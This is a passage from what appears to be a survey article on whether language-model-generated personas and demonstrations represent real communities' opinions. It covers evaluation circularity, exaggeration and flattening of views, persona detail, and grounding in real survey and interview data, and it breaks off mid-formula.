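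The prompt also had an advantage unrelated to learning a community's outlook. The 12 demonstrations were all the ones GPT-4o had written for that forum and topic, so three of them came from the same response as the test question and drew on the same comments. For example, one topic was the online argument over whether a woman alone in a forest should prefer to meet a bear or a man. A demonstration explains the choice of the bear as "feeling safer from malicious intent." A test question then asks what comparison people often make between bears and men, with "danger level" and "sexual violence" among the options. The demonstration gives the student a strong hint about which option GPT-4o chose for r/Feminism.

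### What the human check could establish

Chen and colleagues asked four volunteers who knew Reddit to check GPT-4o's work using a form with 30 sections, each about one topic from one pair of forums. For two open-ended questions, the volunteers saw both of GPT-4o's answers and judged which forum each belonged to. For one multiple-choice question, they picked an option on a forum's behalf. The researchers dropped sections about forums that a volunteer didn't know and combined the remaining votes.

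The combined human votes agreed with GPT-4o at a Cohen's kappa of 0.815. With two options, chance agreement is about 50%, so the two matched about 91% of the time.

The best models' 65% accuracy can't be fairly compared with the 81% human accuracy that Chen and colleagues report in their abstract. The annotators chose between two options, apparently the two forums' own answers, while the models chose among four. The 81% also may not be an accuracy, since the body of the paper gives no such accuracy and the figure looks a lot like the kappa.

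The agreement still makes it unlikely that GPT-4o often mixed up the forums or wrote answers that nobody would associate with them. But the annotators didn't have to be members, and a person can know a forum's reputation without knowing what its members think.

The task also favors exaggerated answers. Suppose a share $p_A$ of one forum's members hold a view, a smaller share $p_B$ of the other's hold it, and everyone else holds the opposite view. An annotator sees one real answer from each forum and has to say which is which. The best strategy is to credit the first forum with the view, and to guess if both answers say the same thing. The annotator will be right this often:

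$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

If 60% of the first forum and 40% of the second hold the view, an annotator can match faithful answers to the right forum 60% of the time, which is little better than chance. If a generator produces a caricature by always giving the view to the first forum and its opposite to the second, the annotator is right every time. Cheng and colleagues count identifiability as part of what makes a caricature, so a high score is hardly evidence that the answers aren't caricatures.

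A high score doesn't prove exaggeration either, because the check can't distinguish a real difference from an invented one. Members of r/keto and r/vegan really do disagree almost completely about eating meat, and a demonstration is supposed to give a typical answer rather than a random member's.

Disagreement inside a forum creates another problem, because each question has only one correct answer per forum. If 70% of members would choose option A, the best possible silver label is A. A student that picks A 70% of the time, as the members do, scores 70% on that question, while one that always picks A scores 100%. The training loss for demonstrations is lowest when the student reproduces the true split, but accuracy against a single label is highest when the student never gives the minority's answer.

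Chen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the silver labels reflect GPT-4o's interpretation and may miss the diversity within a community, that contrasting two forums can hide variation inside each, and that the format can penalize valid answers. They also warn that the test may favor models that resemble GPT-4o. Their results contain slight evidence of this. With on-topic demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini had the best score in seven of the 19 subject areas, more than any other model. But it may just be good at the task, and some areas had few test items, such as music with 48 and abortion with 32.

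### Agreeing with the generator instead of the group

In the earlier study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels for r/Conservative matched the annotators' answers only 55% of the time. If those labels were used as the answer key, a student model that answered exactly as the annotators did would score 55%, while one that copied GPT-4o would score 100%. A developer who made the student match the annotators more closely could therefore see its score fall.

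Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this kind of circularity in tests of mathematics and language understanding. They had seven models write tests, then compared each model's score on its own test with its score on a human-written one. They divided every score by the average score of a set of reference models, so that an easy test wouldn't make a model look strong. The models' relative scores were higher on their own tests than on the human-written ones, by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding.

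Wrong labels caused about two-thirds of the inflation in mathematics and four-fifths in language understanding. The choice of questions and the style of writing mattered much less. A model would make a mistake when writing the answer key and repeat it when taking the test. In a test of a community's views, the repeated mistake would be a stereotype. The student is usually a different model from the generator, but it learns to make the same mistakes by training on the generator's demonstrations.

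Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by having models rewrite each other's questions and correct each other's labels, and by giving less weight to tests that seemed biased. The correlation with results on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method works because different models tend to get different mathematics problems wrong. It would help less with a stereotype that all the models learned from the same web text.

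The risk may be greatest for communities that the generator knows least about. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara and then grade translations of them into English. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked its own translations first. The bias was larger when a model both wrote the texts and graded the translations than when it only wrote the texts. Although the prompt asked for varied topics and styles, each model's texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts. Xu and colleagues think that a model with limited knowledge of a language falls back on a few patterns. A generator with limited knowledge of a small community might do the same, but they studied translation, not opinions.

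Developers can avoid multiple-choice labels by asking another model to judge the student's free-text answers, but the judge may be biased too. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 general prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against each other. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged their two students, each gave its own a win rate 24% to 28% above the two judges' average. The effect was almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias depends on which models are involved.

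The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students, so the bias didn't come from recognizing them. They seem to have responded to style and formatting. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove these, the bias fell by about half for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The bias was stronger on subjective questions, which is a concern when judging a community's opinions. Putting four of the generator's examples in the prompt, instead of fine-tuning on its answers, produced no bias in the generator's favor.

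A judge model from an unrelated company should therefore be fairer to the student's style. But a developer still can't use it to find out what the community thinks, and it may share the generator's stereotypes.

### Right totals, wrong combinations

Real survey answers provide an independent check because the generator didn't write them. The usual comparison takes one question at a time and checks whether the student gives each answer as often as people do. A student can match these frequencies, called marginal distributions, on every question and still combine answers in ways that real people don't.

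Suppose a town forum has 100 members. Fifty want the town to build more housing, and 50 want it to raise property taxes. The table shows four ways those answers could combine.

| Housing, taxes | Real members | Model with no link | Model with the link reversed | Model with the link too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 40 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Yes, no | 10 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| No, yes | 10 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
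| No, no | 40 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |

Every column has 50 people in favor of more housing and 50 in favor of higher taxes, so all three models would pass a check of each question alone. But among those who want more housing, 80% of real members also accept higher taxes, compared with 50%, 20% and 100% in the three models. The third model has no one who wants more housing but not higher taxes, although ten real members do.

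*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. It compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small model, answer as ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. The first was a persona prompt, and the second was OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with a separate fine-tuned add-on for each group, trained on Reddit answers from forums such as r/AskAGerman. People wrote those answers, so the study tests fine-tuning on a group's text, not on examples written by a model.

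For most groups, fine-tuning came closer to the survey's totals than persona prompts did. Persona prompts produced less varied answers than people gave, and sometimes produced the same answer in all 500 attempts. Fine-tuning often overstated the disagreement within a group.

To measure the links between questions, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to every question. For each pair of questions, they checked whether the groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They then correlated the pattern in the models' answers with the pattern in real people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for persona prompts and 0.09 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the correlation rose to 0.24 for persona prompts and fell to about zero for fine-tuning.

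So the method that did better on totals did worse on links. That reversal isn't completely firm, because the fine-tuned model's correlations between individual questions were slightly closer in size to the human ones, even though their pattern was further off. Both methods were far from the human results on either measure.

Phi-3's answers were also unstable. Reversing the order of the answer options moved its average answer by about a fifth of the scale. Williams and colleagues balanced this by reversing the options half the time, but a model this unstable might miss the links whatever the method. Barrie and Cerina found distorted links across 28 models, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

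Their measure would also miss the fault in the town forum. It compares the averages of ten groups, and the simulated respondents answered every question separately, so no two answers can be linked to the same person. Williams and colleagues suggest having each simulated person answer the whole survey, taking their earlier answers into account each time.

### Checks that would catch each fault

Detecting misportrayal requires answers from real members that were not given to the generator or the student. The questions should also come from another source, since the generator might omit subjects it has learned little about. Collecting outsiders' guesses too, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the student's answers are closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

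A small sample can expose a serious error. If 70% of 30 randomly chosen members support a policy, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. That is enough to rule out a student model's estimate of 95% support, but not an estimate of 80%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 members.

Those members should include the community's own subgroups. A student that overstates support by 20 points among younger members and understates it by 20 among older ones could match the overall figure exactly. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, recommend choosing the subgroups and the largest acceptable error before looking at the results. Four of the seven authors work for Artificial Societies, a company that works on simulated respondents, so they have a commercial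 interest in the field, but their standard is demanding.

To check for exaggeration, the developer needs members of at least two communities, so that the real gap between the communities can be compared with the gap in the student model's answers. If the student's gap is much wider, the student is exaggerating, even if annotators can easily tell its answers apart. Simple non-AI baselines and Cheng and colleagues' caricature score can add to this comparison but can't replace it.

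A developer can detect flattening by asking the student the same question many times, at the temperature it will use in deployment, and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of the members' answers. Checking averages isn't enough. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), simulated respondents came close to the average answer of people with the same characteristics but only weakly matched the individuals they simulated. More spread isn't always better, as OpinionGPT's results show. The answers also have to fall on the right options, and many from Bafna and colleagues' fine-tuned models did not.

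To check the correlations between answers, a developer needs the same members to answer several questions and the student to answer them all as one simulated member. People aren't perfectly consistent, so a perfect correlation is a warning sign, and the developer should treat correlations stronger than the members' as a failure. The student should also get the questions in the same order as the members, because order can change the correlation. Kutzner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other.

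Survey questions can't check tone or an account of what someone's life is like, so members of the group have to judge these by reading the answers. Mixing generated answers with real ones, without labels, would keep readers from marking an answer down just because a model wrote it. They should also read a whole set at a time, because a non-binary reader might find any one answer about pronouns fine and notice the problem only after reading twenty of them.

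## Does a more detailed persona help?

A persona such as "a 45-year-old woman from Ohio" gives a generator little to work with except stereotypes about middle-aged women and Ohio. If the prompt adds that she repairs boats, left her church and distrusts her union, the generator might write as that particular woman. A thousand personas this detailed might then disagree with one another as much as a thousand real people do.

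But where a persona's details come from matters more than how many there are. A model can invent details like the boats and the union, a developer can draw them at random using population statistics, or they can come from a real person's answers.

### When a model invents the detail

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, built personas with increasing amounts of model-written text:

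1. **Census traits only.** Each persona had an age, sex, race and state, sampled so that the combinations occurred as often as they do in the US population.
2. **Objective traits.** A model added details such as income, education and occupation, choosing from fixed lists.
3. **Subjective traits.** The model also made up details such as political affiliation and hobbies.
4. **Free description.** The model wrote whatever it liked about a person with the given census traits.

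Six open models wrote about a million personas in all, based on 1,000 people sampled per state, and models then voted as these personas in the 2024 presidential election. The personas with only census traits came closest to the real result, and the vote moved left as the models wrote more of each persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free-form descriptions and cast the votes, every state went Democratic. The vote also moved left for the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

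Li and colleagues also had each model vote as personas that the other models had written. The bias appeared across these combinations too, so it doesn't come only from models responding to their own writing. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so a developer can't assume the error always favors Democrats.

The descriptions were also very positive. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship, which Li and colleagues think helps explain the drift. A simpler cause may be that, from the third level on, the model could choose a persona's politics, and generating too many Democrats would by itself skew the election result.

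Skewed descriptions can give the wrong total even if every answer suits its persona. For a person with census traits *x*, the chance of answer *a* depends on which details *d* the model writes:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_d P_{\text{write}}(d \mid x)\,P_{\text{answer}}(a \mid x, d)$$

Suppose 40% of a state's people are active in community groups. Of these, 65% vote Democratic, compared with 40% of everyone else, so the state splits evenly. If the model makes 90% of its personas active in community groups, the Democratic share rises to 62.5%, even though the model uses the correct voting rates for both groups. If it also assigns each persona the most likely vote for its group, the share becomes 90%.

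To build the PERSONA collection, Castricato and colleagues started from census records and had GPT-4 fill in open-ended details. Those details may be skewed, and matching the personas with questions at random doesn't correct the skew.

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models even more freedom. Five models received 826 completed personality questionnaires and invented a person to fit each one, including age, race and religion. The researchers then changed the answers to maximize psychoticism, a trait psychologists link to aggression and antisocial behavior, and had the models invent people again. The table shows percentages of the invented people.

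| Model | Women | White | Non-binary | Non-binary, psychoticism maximized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 99 | 29 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 89 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 62 | 3 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 99 | 0 | 0.4 |

No model made more than about 1% of the invented people in the original set Black, and none made anyone Muslim or Jewish. The questionnaires have no correct answer for race or religion, because GPT-4o filled them in while simulating a group of students. But that group was 79% women and had an average age of about 19, while the invented people's average age was 28 to 32 and their share of women ranged from 0% to 91%.

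The last column is more worrying because two of the models made almost every persona with hostile answers non-binary, though Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+. If a developer generated personas this way and then picked the non-binary ones to write demonstrations, the group could contain far too many antisocial people, even though each persona might look like a vivid individual.

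### How much variety the detail adds

Even inaccurate detail might still make the answers less alike. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested this with 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas. The short version of one persona was "a PR manager", and the long version added "with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers".

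One measure of variety was how much software could compress the answers, since repetitive text compresses more. A lower compression ratio means more variety. For Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio was 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with either a short or a long one. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a long one. Asking Llama to keep its answers about as long as people's lowered the ratio to 2.57, more than any persona did. A measure meant to capture similarity in meaning barely changed.

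These results are only about wording. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) examined opinions by having seven models answer 100 questions on subjects such as religion and gender politics. The same 20 imaginary people appeared at four levels of detail, from a single sentence giving an occupation to a profile with a 150-word life story. Another model extracted each opinion from the answers, and software measured how far apart the opinions were in meaning.

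The occupation alone produced most of the gain in variety on most models. Adding name, age, race, gender and location made the opinions less varied on three of the seven models. Education, income, religion and politics added almost nothing, while the life story brought a modest improvement. Perhaps the demographic labels make the answers more stereotypical, but the experiment doesn't establish why variety fell. It also includes no human answers, so it can't show whether teachers or nurses hold the additional opinions.

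A more detailed persona doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that removing demographic and personality information had no consistent effect on how well models reproduced people's changes of opinion.

### Designing the whole population

Writing personas one at a time does not control the overall mix. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) rejects the claim that independently simulated people add up to a realistic population. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) designed the population as a whole, with considerable success.

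Their method starts from a short description of a setting, such as users of food delivery apps in London. A model lists a few dimensions on which people might differ and writes survey questions about them. A program then places 25 personas at different points along those dimensions, and a model fills in their descriptions. The personas answer the questions, and the program's scores depend on how widely the answers spread. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the best versions, improved the program over 500 rounds.

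On ten new questionnaires, the best program scored 0.82 for coverage of the possible answers. Nemotron Personas, a collection that follows US demographic statistics, scored 0.73. A program that Claude Opus 4.6 had revised to increase diversity scored 0.65.

Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas with 1,000 real people who had taken a personality test. Their personas covered 62.9% of the human range, and 98% of them fell within it. Nemotron covered 51.5%. Their personas also came closest to the real frequencies, scoring 0.99 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 2.16 for the diversity program and 3.00 for Nemotron.

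Surprisingly, a method that ignores frequencies matched them better than one built on demographic statistics. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to ordinary personas clustering around agreeable, stereotypical answers, so spreading them out also moves them closer to real people. This is good evidence that a model can portray a much wider range of people than it does by default. However, the comparison covers personality, not a group's opinions, and the personas still missed over a third of the human range.

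A set of personas can also include rare combinations of views without matching how often they occur. Suppose a forum's members are split on lower taxes and legal marijuana as shown in the table, and a developer divides 100 personas evenly among the four combinations.

| Lower taxes, legal marijuana | Members (%) | Personas | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 70 | 25 | 2.8 |
| Yes, no | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
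| No, yes | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| No, no | 1 | 25 | 0.04 |

The personas cover the full range of views, which is what someone testing a chatbot for rare failures needs. But a student model trained on one demonstration from each persona would learn that a quarter of the forum opposes both policies, when only 1% does.

Paglieri and colleagues reply that a developer can always resample a population that covers everything to match the real frequencies. That is true in principle. If $p_i$ is a combination's share among members and $q_i$ its share among personas, each persona gets the weight $w_i = p_i/q_i$. The cost is a smaller effective sample:

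$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The sums run over all the personas. In the example, the 100 weighted personas are equivalent to about 46 equally weighted ones. This reduction is acceptable when personas are easy to generate.

The method may solve the problem of missing views, but the developer still has to find out how common each view is (the 70, 20, 9 and 1), which is harder. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, and even a survey of 100 members has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the membership. Weights also can't restore a combination of traits that no persona has.

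### Giving personas stable differences

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, use chance more deliberately. They first confirmed that personas with only demographic and political labels match their party's positions too closely. Across three models and three American surveys, answers on unrelated subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only leading commercial model they tested, was the most extreme.

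Life stories and higher temperatures weakened these correlations, but mostly by making each persona answer more randomly. To see why that looks like an improvement, let ρ be an answer's reliability, meaning the correlation between two answers from the same person to the same question. If the randomness in different answers is independent, then:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

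Suppose the personas' underlying views on climate and veterans' care have a correlation of 0.5, twice the real figure. If the reliability of both answers is 0.5, the observed correlation falls to 0.25 and appears correct. It falls because the personas have become less likely to give the same answer twice, which doesn't make them more like real people.

When real people retook one of the surveys ten days later, they switched sides on an issue 8.1% of the time. With the usual remedies, the rate for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, was 14.9% to 18.1%.

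Bang and colleagues therefore gave each persona a random set of lasting differences: a level of interest in politics, an importance rating for each of six values such as tradition and security, and instructions about where it departs from its own party. A Democratic persona might be told that its views on taxes are somewhat more conservative than those of most people who share its politics. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party more often, in line with research finding that consistent ideologies are mostly confined to politically engaged people.

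Bang and colleagues then raised the probability of each persona's most likely answers to make it consistent, and shifted the totals to match published survey results for each party. With Qwen, these personas changed sides 7.4% of the time. Among methods compared at the same level of reliability, theirs reproduced the links between answers best in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. On the ten-day survey with Qwen, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second sample of real people.

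When Bang and colleagues replaced the lasting differences in their personas with hobbies and daily routines written in the same form, the error rose from 1.68 to 2.10. The personas needed differences relevant to the questions, and extra words alone did little.

This is a promising way to write demonstrations because the developer, not the generator, decides how often members depart from the majority view. It also improves on the coin flips Singh and colleagues used for their personas, since the departures follow a pattern researchers have observed in real people. But the prompt has to name every subject on which a persona might differ, and the totals have to come from a real survey. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method beat the alternatives when Bang and colleagues adjusted only the overall totals, but lost when they adjusted the totals for each party. It may also work poorly for small communities,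 because all three surveys concern American politics, where party is the main division.

Population statistics can supply more than political views. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects variables and relationships from over 11,000 studies of people, so a developer can look up which traits matter for a task and how they are related. The developer then doesn't have to rely on a model's guess, but only if somebody has studied the group.

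### Using a real person's answers

Building personas from real people's survey answers avoids invented traits, but the personas can still misrepresent the group. Michailidis and colleagues built theirs from Americans' responses to a national election survey. When the personas included all of this information, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the simulated partisans' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than the gap among the survey respondents.

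Removing detail from the personas made the simulated network more realistic. The researchers deleted statements about whom the person loved or hated, then the party label, then the past vote, but kept ideology and important issues. Cross-party connections rose from almost none towards the roughly 20% that other researchers had found among American legislators on Twitter. But no version matched all the real-world figures, and by the time the network looked realistic, the personas' feelings about the parties had become too mild.

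Adding unrelated detail didn't help. When half the personas loved soccer and half hated it, political division stayed the same. Once the political statements were gone, the personas began to separate over soccer too.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, or how much a trait matters to the person at a given moment. A survey makes everyone give an opinion of the president, including people who rarely think about politics. When that answer is written into a persona, it becomes an instruction that applies all the time.

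Models also make little use of what real answers reveal about an individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalyzed the predictions from Peng and colleagues' studies, where giving models hundreds of a person's earlier answers had barely improved accuracy. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. A model can score well on accuracy by predicting the average for everyone, so they measured only how well it predicted the deviations.

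With an empty persona, GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for 0.10% of the variation in those deviations. Adding demographics raised this to 2.19%, and using the person's full survey record raised it to 4.44%. Real detail helped, but even the full record left more than 95% of the variation unexplained.

Some of the variation in deviations is unpredictable, because people don't always give the same answer twice. But in a related dataset where the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of this variation was stable. A standard statistical method predicted 9.0% of the variation and GPT-4.1 predicted 4.4% from the same records, though the statistical method had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions.

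Relevance seems to matter more than quantity here too. In the dataset with repeated questions, the model's predictions of individual reactions to particular questions captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation for questions about policy support, but only 0.4 points for other questions. Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the records lacked information relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use it.

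When the goal is to demonstrate a group's views, getting individuals' opinions wrong may not matter if the simulated members hold the right mix of opinions overall. But the mix was usually too narrow as well, including when GPT-4.1 simulated Baltimore residents from 258 of their own answers.

### The same person in different settings

A persona can describe someone accurately and still be wrong about how they would respond in a particular situation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that every fixed persona has this fault, however detailed. Their example is a city that tests the wording of a flood alert on simulated residents. A resident who distrusts the authorities may ignore the city's text message but leave at once when a neighbor knocks. If the persona says "distrusts authorities", the simulated resident will ignore every alert.

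Harry and Feng divide behavior into what is usual for the person, what is usual for the setting, and that person's own reaction to that setting. They prove that a fixed persona can't reproduce this reaction if neither the persona nor the choice of setting carries any information about it. The proof depends heavily on that assumption, and they acknowledge that a persona including what someone wrote in several settings could carry such information.

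Harry and Feng also tested the idea on 1,667 Reddit users who had each posted in three forums. Stable differences between people explained only about 1% of the variation in their personality scores. For simulated users with fixed personas, the figure was 91%, or 80% if the prompt also named the forum. Harry and Feng's alternative, which first chooses an identity to suit the forum and then answers from it, reduced the figure to 29%. But no version predicted individual users' reactions, as the average correlations were 0.03 or less.

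The 1% probably understates how consistent people are, because a single Reddit post is weak evidence of anyone's personality. The people in Ahn and colleagues' data were much more consistent when they answered the same survey questions again. Both findings can be true, since someone can hold steady views on taxes and still sound very different in a support group than in an argument about football.

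In another test, Harry and Feng simulated Black Americans' reactions to advertisements for a clinical trial. Fixed personas matched the direction of five of six effects from a real study. After they added one sentence to the prompt naming the advertisement's theme, the personas matched none. A developer who had tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the personas were realistic.

How much it matters to specify a setting depends on the group. Demonstrations for r/keto already have one, because the student model is supposed to answer as members do on that forum. "Nurses" or "non-binary people" have no single setting, so a developer has to decide whether the answer is for colleagues, strangers or a survey, and specify that in the prompt.

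### Choosing what to add

Invented life stories are the hardest persona detail to justify. They can make demonstrations sound less alike, but none of these studies shows that they bring a group's simulated opinions closer to those of its real members, and Li and colleagues found that they can move the simulated opinions further away. A developer who wants variety can get much of it from one sentence about a person's occupation.

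Traits drawn from population statistics are better for getting the mix right, if they are relevant to the question. Accurate demographics alone aren't enough, as Nemotron's narrow range of personalities suggests. Real people's answers best show which views occur together, and posts or interviews can add what a questionnaire leaves out. Even then, the developer should include only details relevant to the question, so a prompt about bread probably shouldn't include a member's opinion of the president.

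## How much do human data and human review help?

Besides using details from real people in a persona, a developer can give the generator their posts or interviews, train the student on their survey answers, ask them to choose between answers, or have them check the finished examples. Posts and interviews mainly improve what the examples say, while survey answers help each view appear about as often as it does in the group. Choices between answers can reveal preferences that a model's default answers don't show, and reviewers catch examples that no member would write.

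### Grounding the examples in members' words

Community-Cross-Instruct turns a forum's posts directly into demonstrations. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) instead uses posts to write personas. Gemma 3 27B wrote a first-person life story for each of about 3,000 users of the social network Bluesky, based on the 100 to 1,000 posts each had made over two years. Other models then answered survey questions as these personas. The main baseline was Anthology, a collection of life stories that a 70-billion-parameter model had made up.

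Rahimzadeh and colleagues matched the SYNTHIA and Anthology personas to the demographics of real respondents in two Pew surveys. They then measured how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the real ones, where 0 is a perfect match. On a survey about biomedical and food issues, both sets scored 0.35, compared with a reference figure of 0.06 for real people. On a survey about AI and human enhancement, SYNTHIA scored 0.38 and Anthology 0.43, compared with 0.08 for real people. SYNTHIA therefore improved on Anthology by about 12% on the second survey and by almost nothing on the first, though it used a much smaller generator.

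The life stories did become more coherent. A model judge found contradictions in 63% of Anthology's personas, 18% of SYNTHIA's and 4% of a human-written set. Rahimzadeh and colleagues think this coherence largely explains the better match with the surveys, but the human-written personas, which had the fewest contradictions, did worst in a preliminary test on the AI survey (0.58).

Grounding also doesn't stop the generator from inventing claims, which a developer would then train on. The posts supported 75% of the claims in a persona when the generator had more than 200 posts to work from, but only 58% when it had fewer than 20.

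People post only about what interests them, whereas an interviewer can ask about everything else. Park and colleagues, whose simulations of 1,052 Americans were too stereotyped when the model saw only demographics, also interviewed each participant for about two hours. An AI system asked the questions by voice, covering life stories and views on social issues. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey from different kinds of information:

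| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3 |
| A short paragraph the person wrote | 59.7 |
| Demographics | 60.4 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

The short paragraph did no better than demographics, even though participants wrote it themselves. In a separate test, simulations based on it matched a demographic stereotype more often than they matched the person, by about 16 percentage points. Simulations based on both the interview and the surveys matched the person more often, by about 4 points. A few sentences from a member may therefore not be enough to override the model's stereotypes about people like them. Accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of each interview transcript removed, so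 the interview didn't have to be two hours long.

An earlier version of this study is known for reporting that interview-based simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own (cited, for example, in *Conditional Endorsement*, 2026). The baseline for that ratio is high. In the revised results, always giving the most common answer scores about 75% (59.3 divided by 79.5).

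For demonstrations, the mix of answers matters more than individual accuracy. Park and colleagues calculated how much of each distortion the richer information removed:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{d_{\text{demographics}} - d_{\text{rich}}}{d_{\text{demographics}} - d_{\text{people}}}$$

When the simulations used interviews and surveys, the standard deviation of their answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human figure, which closed 57% of the gap. The excess link between attitudes and political ideology shrank by about 60%. Seven of the eight distortions measured shrank by roughly half. The exception was a tendency to behave too rationally in games played for money.

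This is the best evidence that grounding reduces both exaggeration and flattening. But the results cover simulated survey answers, not a student model trained on grounded demonstrations. Several of the researchers also have a stake in companies that build such simulations.

### Training on real survey answers

A developer who has survey results can skip the generator. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. For each question and each of 22 groups, such as Southerners or Muslims, the target was the percentage of the group that chose each option. Training minimized the gap between these percentages and the model's probabilities:

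$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{group}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{group}}(a)}{p_{\text{model}}(a)}$$

As with the loss from demonstrations, *D* is lowest when the model reproduces the group's split exactly.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 other questions, again measuring how far the models' answers would have to move to match people's. Before training, the distance ranged from 0.138 to 0.173, compared with 0.178 for giving every option equal probability. Training reduced it to between 0.094 and 0.106. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 46%, but the individual models' results on this test work out to reductions of 32% to 40%. Repeated samples of real respondents differ by only 0.031, so a sizable error remained.

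The training target made an enormous difference, as these results for the smallest Llama model show:

| Training target for each question and group | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 |
| Only the most common answer | 0.163 |
| 50 copies of the question, with answers in the group's proportions | 0.110 |
| 100 copies, with answers in the group's proportions | 0.107 |
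| The percentages themselves | 0.106 |

Training on only the most common answer barely helped, even though those answers all came from real people. CultureLLM and Community-Cross-Instruct both give the student one answer per group. The rows with copies are encouraging because a developer can structure demonstrations the same way, writing many answers to each question in the right proportions. The student might then learn the split almost as well as it would from the percentages. These results are for multiple-choice answers, though, and free text may be harder to learn from.

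The trained models also improved on groups that were missing from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29. They remained less accurate for small religious groups. For Muslims, the distance fell from 0.202 to 0.159, while for Democrats it fell from 0.172 to 0.099. Part of the difference comes from the surveys. Muslims made up only 0.7% of respondents in one of them, so their true percentages are uncertain.

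Park and colleagues found that survey training works much better when the model has more than demographic information about each person. An open model trained on other participants' answers reached 62.2% accuracy and removed a median of 28% of the distortions when given only demographics. When given interviews and surveys, it reached 75.2% accuracy and removed a median of 69%.

Surveys can't teach a student model how members explain themselves, what they find funny or which questions they would ask. Most online communities also have no survey to train on. A developer could take the proportions of opinions from a small survey and the wording from members' posts.

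### Asking people which answers they prefer

In most preference training, people can choose only between answers that a model wrote, so if those answers are similar, people can't show that they would prefer something different. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers are secular, a religious person might pick the shorter or warmer one, and the developer won't learn that they wanted a religious answer.

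More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Suppose a person's score for an answer is *r* = *af* + *bw*, where *f* is 1 if the answer appeals to faith and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is how warm it is. The usual model of choice gives the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 as:

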